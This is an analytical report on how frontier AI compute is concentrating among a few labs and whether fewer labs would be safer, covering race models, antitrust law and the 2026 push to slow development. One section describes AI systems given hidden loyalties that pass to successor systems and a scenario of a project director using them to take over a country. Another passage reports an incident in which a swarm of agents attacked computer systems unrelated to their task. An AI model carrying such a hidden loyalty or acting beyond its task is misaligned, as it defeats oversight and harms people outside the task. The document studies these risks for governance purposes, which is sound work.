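Two labs could end up with most of the world's compute without any exclusive contract. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two largest labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80% in five.

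Recent growth has been close to that pace. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If each lab's compute grows as fast as its spending (fourfold a year for Anthropic, threefold for OpenAI) while the world's grows 2.6-fold, their joint share will reach about 24% after one year.

Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, and it is not a forecast. Once two labs use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as chip production. To quadruple every year after that, they would need investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The labs would probably slow down well before then, but even a much smaller rise in their share would leave less compute for a newcomer.

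### Does less compute put a lab out of the running?

Chinese developers and developers of open-weight models are the best test of whether a company can build frontier AI with less compute. Many of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. These developers have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

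Open-weight models trail the frontier by months rather than years. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of the lag, most of them based on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an estimate for hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 public and private tests.

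| Models | What was tested | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Open-weight, January–May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| Open-weight, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Open-weight, October 2026 | Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight, 2026 | Cyber capability (AISI) | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
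| Open-weight | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| Chinese, since 2023 | General capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that some developers tune their models to the public tests. The estimates also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, credits greater efficiency for a narrowing gap in September. Two months later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap could reach nine months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* could reconcile these reports. It describes a cycle in which a leading lab pulls ahead with a new method, then the gap shrinks as other labs work out how to copy it, until the next breakthrough.

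#### What the lag measures

A four-month lag means that the leaders' models reached the follower's current level four months ago, but it does not measure how far ahead they are today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 51 on an index of difficult tests. It matched a model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier, but by June 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. If AI progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger gap in capability.

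The lag also excludes unreleased models and doesn't measure how many users a developer can serve. A small lab might match last spring's best model and still lack the chips to sell it widely.

#### Efficiency, distillation and capital

Developers that follow the leaders can train comparable models with much less computation, according to data published by Epoch AI. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, took about one-eleventh as much computation to train as GPT-5, which was less than six months older. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scored 150. Grok 4 took perhaps 86 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5 and scored 147. The computation estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and the differences in score are within the margin of error, but a large training run clearly does not guarantee a better model.

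*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways for a lab to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute:

- **Inventing better methods.** This probably favours the richer labs, because testing a new method takes a lot of compute and they can pay more for researchers.
- **Copying the leaders' methods.** This helps, but the leaders can copy too, and the follower still needs months to train its own model.
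- **Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers.** This may make training several times more efficient.

Distillation helps most. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 80%. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29%. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap without closing it.

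A follower that relies on distillation also depends on the leaders, who can keep their best models private or block customers who seem to be copying them. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, according to Osmonbekov, though analysts also give other explanations for the companies' progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese labs can do with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and distilled answers. A small lag therefore does not show that a developer could reach the frontier alone.

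Chinese labs lack compute mainly because of US export controls and limited capital, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Private contracts play a smaller part, but the Chinese labs' position still suggests that a Western lab that could get only a tenth of the leaders' compute could probably stay within a year of the frontier and sell cheaper models, but would be unlikely to lead. Epoch AI finds that every model to set a new high on its index since 2023 has come from the United States.

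Smaller labs may get little compute. Reflection AI, for example, pays SpaceX $150 million a month to rent it. At the prices SpaceX charges Google and Anthropic, that would cover about 45,000 to 68,000 H100-equivalents, or 7–11% of SpaceXAI's fleet in December 2025.

### Contracts or economies of scale?

Vipra and Korinek predicted a concentrated frontier in 2023, before most of these deals existed. They cited the high cost of training and the ability of one model to serve many industries. Early entrants also get first claim on data, engineers and compute, and later ones pay more. Vipra and Korinek expected much stronger competition behind the frontier, where developers need less of all these resources. The short lag of open-weight models behind the frontier fits that prediction.

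Exclusive cloud contracts have been treated as a form of vertical integration. Such a contract protects a lab during a shortage, but it can also force a competitor to find its own cloud partner before entering the market.

OpenAI, the largest lab, grew its compute fleet almost fourfold in 2024, the last full year of Microsoft's exclusivity, and 4.5-fold in 2025, when it had more suppliers to choose from. This suggests that exclusivity was not a major cause of concentration, because ending it would then have spread compute more widely. However, this is only one case, and OpenAI's revenue was also growing quickly.

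Anthropic's growth also suggests that revenue is the main cause. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and in April it signed multi-gigawatt agreements with Amazon and Google. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely reason the hourly price of renting GPUs has risen about 30% this year. Smaller labs have to pay the higher price even if no supplier has turned them away.

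Contracts can still make a lead last longer. A lab with high revenue in 2026 can reserve chips for 2028, and a competitor with a better model in 2027 may find few left. Hagiu and Wright (2025), cited by the OECD, are more optimistic. They expect each large company to encourage competition in the parts of the industry where it is weak, which could leave at least seven major companies competing in most parts of the industry. AMD's deals and Google's TPU sales are consistent with this, but so far they have mostly helped companies that were already large.

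The contracts seem to be more a result of scale and revenue than a cause. Banning exclusive clauses would therefore do little to help a new frontier lab get started, though it could help rival cloud providers and chip designers.

### What might help

Shorter terms would work best if they applied only to the exclusive part of a contract. OpenAI could still lease the Ohio campus for 20 years, so that lenders could be repaid, but promise Nvidia exclusivity for only the first generation of chips. Rival designers could then compete to supply the next one. Shortening the whole contract would be risky. Under the SpaceX lease, for example, Anthropic could lose a large part of its compute on 90 days' notice.

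**Limits on the right of first refusal** could be simple. The holder might have two weeks to match a rival's offer, and lose the business if it could not deliver the chips by the date the rival promised. Rival suppliers would then waste less time on offers they could not win. Such limits would have been useful in 2025, but Microsoft has since given up its right of first refusal, and the other deals in the comparison disclose no similar right.

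Non-discrimination duties would bar a dominant chip supplier from favouring some customers. The OECD notes that "fair" and "reasonable" terms would be hard to define in an industry that spends so much on research. Nvidia has already accepted such a duty. When it bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China's competition authority made it promise to supply Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms for six years. The authority later began investigating whether Nvidia had broken that promise.

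A shortage makes the duty harder to apply, because the supplier still has to decide who waits. Filling the same percentage of every order rewards customers that exaggerate their needs, and filling orders by date favours those that can commit years ahead. Requiring dominant suppliers to give regulators their order and delivery dates would be a more practical first step. Regulators could then check whether Nvidia delivers sooner to the labs it part-owns than to others.

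Firewalls can protect a lab's secrets from a supplier that also builds models. The conditions on Nvidia's acquisition of Mellanox included a firewall that required Nvidia to protect other companies' confidential information and keep its GPU and networking teams separate. A similar rule could cover Anthropic's usage data at SpaceX, but it would not affect how many chips SpaceX rents out.

Resale rights would let a lab rent out reserved capacity it does not need. The lab could also change suppliers more easily, because the rent would cover some of what it owes under the old contract. Cloud companies might reasonably insist on checking the new tenant's security and credit. Resale would release little compute while every large lab is short of it, but it could release a lot if one lab's growth stalled.

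Public compute can help researchers who cannot afford commercial prices. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to greatly increase funding for the National AI Research Resource, which provides computing for public research. Supporting a frontier lab would be far more expensive. At SpaceX's prices, renting as much compute as SpaceXAI used in December 2025 would cost about $16 billion to $24 billion a year. In a shortage, the government would also take those chips from other users.

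Government priority rules could decide which buyers a chip supplier serves first. CNAS argues that every chip exported to a competitor such as China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. But putting American buyers first would probably help OpenAI and Anthropic most, because they place the largest orders.

A government could instead reserve chips for small buyers, much as Nvidia reportedly wanted its cloud partners to do. It would need to limit how much of this capacity is resold to large labs, since help for small clouds does not always reach small customers. Vipra and Korinek describe how Nvidia gave CoreWeave preferential access to chips to increase competition among clouds, but Microsoft then rented CoreWeave's capacity for OpenAI. To create a sixth frontier lab, officials would have to give one company a very large share instead of dividing the chips among many.

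## Would fewer frontier developers be safer?

A sixth frontier lab would give customers more choice and probably lower prices, but it might also make AI more dangerous. A lab that fears falling behind a competitor may spend less time testing its models. Some researchers expect future models to be so capable that one serious mistake could harm people who never used them, or that the models could escape human control. If those researchers are right, contracts that keep newcomers out might have a safety benefit that prices and market shares do not measure. The contracts would also leave fewer companies in control of a very powerful technology.

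### Cutting corners to win

A lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people outside the lab, so the lab has little commercial reason to risk losing those customers.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

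1. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ. Every value in that range is equally likely, and the teams' capabilities are independent of each other.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

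A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 1 − *e* if another team wins with a safe AI, and 0 if there is a disaster. The paper calls *e* enmity, and it measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. When *e* is 0, they do not care who wins, and when it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the extra risk matters only if the team wins. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

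*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams make each team less careful, because a team that will probably not win has less reason to worry about what would happen if it did.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1). Weaker teams take more risks, but the most capable team still wins. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. A leader ahead by *d* can choose a safety level of *d*/*e*, but at any higher level the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake.

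The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity and μ | What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | Their own capability | 67% | 83% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | Their own capability | 56% | 72% |
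| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 5 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 5 | Their own capability | 3% | 1% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 5 | Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% |

Having fewer teams usually lowers the risk, as does less enmity between them. Teams are most careful when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. However, five teams are safer than two when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

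The results depend heavily on the assumption that working more safely always slows a team down. If careful engineering also made a product that customers preferred, a team could be both safer and more likely to win. The model also assumes that the first AI ends the contest, so the losers' precautions never matter. In the model, each additional team brings its own capability instead of taking talent or chips from the others, and teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another.

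The model also provides a good objection to using it to argue for fewer labs. When capabilities are public, the risk depends on how close the top two teams are. At an enmity of 1, two teams 0.1 apart in capability face a 90% chance of disaster, while a leader 0.6 ahead of four followers faces only 40%. Extra teams raise the average risk because they make a close second place more likely.

Compute deals have so far left several labs with similar amounts of compute at the frontier. Epoch AI's median estimates give OpenAI only about 10% more compute than Google DeepMind in December 2025. SpaceX's lease then moved chips from the smallest of the five large labs to Anthropic, which would have brought Anthropic within 15% of OpenAI if nothing else had changed. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, but concentrating it among a few close rivals could make a race more intense.

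### How much would merging labs help?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide a fixed pool of resources, which is closer to a chip shortage. The firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety, and in the model a larger part of the pool goes to speed when there are more firms.

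When more than a certain number of firms compete, they race to build AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem with illustrative numbers. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab that moves faster gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier and a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it counts only its own share of the danger it adds. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the total hazard by a large enough amount.

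| Labs | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The figures for one lab follow from Gan's formula and are the same as when several labs act as one. Going from four labs to two lowers the risk by 28 percentage points, and going from two to one lowers it by another 47, so most of the benefit requires a monopoly. A market with two or three labs would have many of the drawbacks of concentration and still have a dangerous race.

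These are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. If the risk with three labs is 25%, having them act as one lowers it to about 4%. The model leaves out foreign rivals and the income labs earn from customers in the meantime.

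Two labs may not behave much worse than one if each can see when the other stops. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that keep earning money from their existing technology after they stop developing it. In the model, two rivals always develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. They stop exactly where the monopolist would if a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit by the same percentage however advanced the firm already is.

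That result requires each firm to notice immediately when the other stops. If they find out too slowly, both may race until a disaster happens. Information about rivals is useful here because firms can react to it, while the teams in the 2013 model choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives another reason for caution about markets with two firms. In its model, both firms may race at full speed even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology.

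### Would a leader use its lead for safety?

The best practical argument for giving one developer more compute than the rest is probably that a lab far ahead of its rivals could stop for several months to study its newest model before building a stronger one. A lab with a close rival would risk its position by doing so.

A leading developer may only be able to pause briefly, however. Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by roughly three to ten months, so a leader that paused for a year could expect others to catch up unless they also slowed down.

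Calendar time could also become a poor measure of a lead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. A four-month lead would then be very large, and the leader might want to extend it instead of using it for safety work.

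A dominant lab could also develop AI faster than several smaller ones. As Vipra and Korinek point out, monopoly profits would give it more money for larger models, and its buying power could get it better terms from chip suppliers. A lab with a large lead can be more careful, but only if its managers choose to be.

There is little direct evidence on whether real labs spend less on safety when competition is closer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that several developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of the measures' long-term effects is limited.

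Simulations provide some weak evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game held between 2020 and 2024. Players who ran technology companies usually emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. The people who ran the games reported these findings themselves. Each game involved at least four main companies or governments, so the sessions cannot show how players would have behaved with fewer competitors.

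Experiments that use AI models in place of human players may be misleading. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 but could make them lose everything. People chose more varied strategies than leading language models, which tended towards extremes.

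### Inspecting and securing fewer labs

Government inspectors could examine five labs more thoroughly than fifty. Governments could also regulate developers through their access to compute. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments can detect large collections of chips, count them and deny them to particular developers, and that a concentrated supply chain makes this easier. For example, a government could require data-centre owners to report very large training runs or to stop serving a developer that broke safety rules.

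But this kind of control depends on having few suppliers rather than few labs. The five hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI compute, so a government could get most of the relevant records from them even if a hundred labs rented their chips. Merging labs would not necessarily reduce the number of sites either, because one lab can use several suppliers. Anthropic uses data centres belonging to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. An exclusive cloud contract would do more than a merger to keep a lab's work in one company's data centres.

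Compute controls also weaken as training becomes more efficient. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 90,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in two years. Inspectors who watch only the largest sites might find each new capability when it first appears but miss the smaller developers that reproduce it later.

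Fewer labs could make it harder for spies and criminals to steal a model, since there would be fewer security systems to break into. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines the effects of combining all Western AGI development in one project. Such a project could spend more on security and get more government help. But it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign governments might attack it earlier and with more resources. If it had more staff and buildings than the separate labs combined, it could even be easier to break into. A government could instead protect several labs, or make strong security a condition of developing the most advanced models.

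### Control by a few people

Even a dictator today needs soldiers and officials who are willing to follow orders. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI more capable than human experts could remove this limit and allow a very small group to seize power, including in a democracy. They describe three dangers:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or company could replace people who might refuse an order with AI systems that always obey.
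- **Secret loyalty.** A lab's leader could give an AI system a hidden instruction to serve that person. The system could pass the instruction on to every later system it helped design, including ones bought by the military.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, break into computers or plan a takeover.

A single dominant lab would make secret loyalties in AI models harder to find, because outsiders might lack the expertise to check its models. The government and military would also depend on one supplier. In a hypothetical scenario by Davidson and colleagues, the US government merges AI development into one project, whose director replaces the researchers with AI and hides a personal loyalty in each new system. The military later deploys those systems, and the director uses them to take over the country.

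Having several labs would not remove the danger, because power can also become concentrated inside each one. A chief executive who controls one of five strong labs might still be able to plant a secret loyalty in its AI, and with five labs, more chief executives could try. Competitors offer protection mainly if they can examine each other's systems, or if the armed forces buy from several labs so that no single lab controls all the military's AI.

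Rules inside a lab could therefore matter as much as the number of labs. Davidson and colleagues recommend outside checks for secret loyalties, security systems that senior executives cannot override, and limits on how much military AI any one person can command. They still advise against merging labs unless a merger is needed to reduce other risks.

### Errors, scrutiny and rivalry over safety

If most companies build their products on one lab's model, a fault in that model can reach all of them. Vipra and Korinek give the example of an attacker who tampers with the model's training data, which could also affect every customised version. The lab could also withdraw access and leave thousands of businesses without a service they depend on.

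Whether more labs would be safer depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each lab has a 5% chance of a serious fault, independent of the others. If one lab serves everyone, there is a 5% chance that a fault affects every customer. With five labs of equal size, there is a 23% chance that at least one fails, but only about a one-in-three-million chance that all five do. Five labs are therefore much safer if a fault affects only a lab's own customers, but one lab is safer if any failure could cause a global catastrophe. Real labs use similar methods and often the same suppliers, so their failures are less independent than in this example.

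Competitors can also find faults in each other's models and have a commercial reason to publicise them. Universities are a weaker substitute, because many cannot afford enough compute to test claims about frontier systems (Marciniak, 2026, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*). Competitors normally see only released models, however, so a regulator with a legal right to examine unreleased models and internal test results could learn more about a single lab than its competitors could.

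Labs may compete on safety as well as speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the AI supply chain and finds that competing companies that build products on a shared AI model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because its customers receive some of the benefit without paying for it.

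This encouraging result probably applies best to faults that customers can notice, such as offensive or false answers. A customer cannot easily tell whether a lab has reduced the chance of a catastrophe from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, and most people who would benefit are not its customers. Labs are therefore likely to compete least on preventing the most harmful outcomes.

### The case for and against one Western project

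Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western AGI project would be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, although teams inside it could still compete for resources and recognition. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best models widely or cheaply. Its leaders would also work closely with the government, so each would be less able to check the other.

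Whether fewer developers would be safer depends partly on how dangerous one thinks AI itself is. Forethought's analysis puts the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, so having a single project could reduce that risk by less than 10 percentage points. In Gan's main example, going from three labs to one would reduce the risk by about 69 points. If a merger raised the chance of permanent dictatorship by 15 points, and dictatorship were as bad as an AI disaster, the merger would be a mistake under Forethought's estimate but worthwhile under Gan's example.

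Forethought thinks that how well AI projects are designed and run matters more than whether there is one or several. A central organisation, for example, might only train and test the basic model, then give several companies a version nearly as capable as the best to adapt and sell. This would reduce duplicate training runs while preserving some competition. Alternatively, labs could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

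### What supply contracts add

People planning a merger of labs can at least choose the more careful lab to lead, whereas a chip supplier usually chooses the customer that will buy or pay the most. The disclosed conditions on recent financing from Google, Amazon and AMD concern things like revenue and chip purchases, not safety, and some reward a lab for expanding quickly.

Minimum payments could also make it more expensive to slow down. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft an average of about $34 billion a year, so it would still owe about $17 billion during a six-month pause in capability research. It could use the chips for safety research or to serve customers instead. But a lab that ordered capacity because it expected a stronger model to attract more customers might not have enough customers to use that capacity without the model.

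Larger supply deals can still improve safety under some conditions. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI less likely to cause a disaster if there are few firms, because each can do more safety work, but more likely to cause one if there are many. Dziuda told UChicago News that policymakers could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Exclusive contracts might also leave a few well-supplied labs, but nobody would have chosen those labs for their caution.

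A supplier could add safety duties to a contract. For example, a cloud company might require independent testing before a very large training run and prompt notice of any serious incident. It could enforce those terms because it controls the chips.

However, Google, Amazon and SpaceX would have a conflict of interest because they also develop AI models. Any of them could use a safety clause as an excuse to delay a competitor, or ignore a violation to keep a large customer. An independent evaluator should therefore decide whether a lab has met the terms. If several suppliers agreed to refuse a lab they considered reckless, they might face an antitrust claim for an illegal boycott.

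Marciniak calls this kind of power "private governance", because a company's contracts and technical decisions can work like public rules. The danger is greatest when customers need a service, cannot easily replace it, do not know how the provider makes decisions and cannot appeal them. A lab that could lose much of its compute on 90 days' notice would be in a similar position.

### Fewer suppliers and fewer countries

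Many labs can depend on few suppliers. TSMC makes nearly all the processors used by the five largest labs, so an earthquake or war in Taiwan could disrupt all five, and a sixth lab would offer little extra protection. A single lab can still have several chip designers and clouds to fall back on, as Anthropic does. Policies that increase the number of labs do not make the supply chain more reliable, and a new lab would not necessarily benefit from policies that add suppliers.

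The five largest labs are all American, so combining their compute might increase the US lead over China and give the combined project more time to work on safety. But Forethought warns that China could respond by combining its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. A project created to beat China might also be politically difficult to slow down, even with a comfortable lead.

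The role-playing games described by Gruetzemacher and colleagues often split companies into American and Chinese blocs. The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Ending competition among American labs could leave this more dangerous race between the US and China in place. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores having several governments develop AGI together. That would still concentrate AI development in one project, but no single country would control it.

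## The 2026 attempt to slow development together

Labs could stop racing without merging if they agreed to slow down. In 2026 the heads of four of the five largest labs said publicly that AI development should slow down, which makes that year the best test so far of whether a few companies can coordinate on safety. They soon showed support for outside inspection, but by early December they had published no agreement on how fast to build AI.

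### From a letter to a proposed law

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The employees warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that each was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

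Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that labs had to slow down because AI was starting to speed up its own development. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

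1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this whatever its competitors did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agreed within hours. But Amodei had acknowledged that some forms of industry coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

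AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. On 15 September, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In early October, the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had been more sympathetic and tried earlier in the year to pass a narrow exemption, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

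The White House preferred voluntary inspection. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

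In November Amodei turned to legislation, proposing a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of development. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

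### Safety or a moat?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. If every lab improves its models more slowly, the leader is more likely to stay ahead.

A joint slowdown could also save labs money. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, more than two-thirds of it on uses other than serving customers. If all the labs halved their research, Anthropic could in principle save about $3 billion every six months without losing customers to a better model. In practice it would save much less, because it has to make minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

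A slowdown can be both profitable and sincere, so the terms of a proposal are more informative than the motives behind it. Felstead suggests allowing joint pauses only in response to specific dangers, through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". A lab that believed in slowing down might well want both regulation and an exemption, so the breadth of the exemption the companies discussed gives more reason for suspicion than their wish for regulation. Some critics of the exemption still support cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" but want structured safety talks.

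Concentration makes an agreement to slow development easier to reach and also more dangerous to allow. Four people could endorse Amodei's proposal in a day because so few companies mattered. But their labs used about 84% of the five largest labs' compute in December 2025, so customers would have few alternatives if all four improved their products more slowly. If four small labs out of fifty made the same agreement, it would hardly affect customers, but it would also do little to make AI safer.

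### What competitors may agree on

American courts study the effects of a long supply contract before ruling it illegal, because the contract may pay for a data centre that nobody would otherwise build. They normally skip that study when competitors agree to limit output, because such agreements are so likely to be harmful. Under this per se rule, defendants cannot argue that their agreement did more good than harm. The Justice Department can also prosecute such agreements as crimes.

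Safety is a weak defence even when a court looks more closely. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A lab that says racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

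Felstead applies the law to four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, developers pause work on similar models until they have added precautions.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
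| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | High, and the per se rule could apply |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with one auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any lab | Substantial, though independent tests help the labs argue for a fuller review |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for labs that comply |

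Separate contracts with the auditor may not help much, since Toys "R" Us lost its case even though it dealt with each toy maker separately.

Labs can cooperate in many ways that do not limit output. Felstead thinks they could probably test each other's models, share reports of safety incidents and build models for safety research together without serious legal trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. The labs would need to keep release dates and pricing plans out of such exchanges. They also could not agree on a minimum price for safer models, even to fund safety research.

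The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already gives joint research some legal protection. Courts must weigh a qualifying research venture's benefits against its harms, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the act excludes agreements that restrict what the participants sell, so Felstead thinks it may not cover a pause in development. He suggests amending it and supports a separate exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, like the one Congress created in 2015 for cybersecurity threats.

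Guidance from regulators would be quicker but weaker. Until December 2024, US agencies generally did not challenge collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The four labs would not have qualified, since they used about 32% of the world's operating AI compute even on the widest measure. A company can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a planned collaboration, but a favourable answer does not stop customers from suing.

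### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, an injunction and permission to represent other subscribers.

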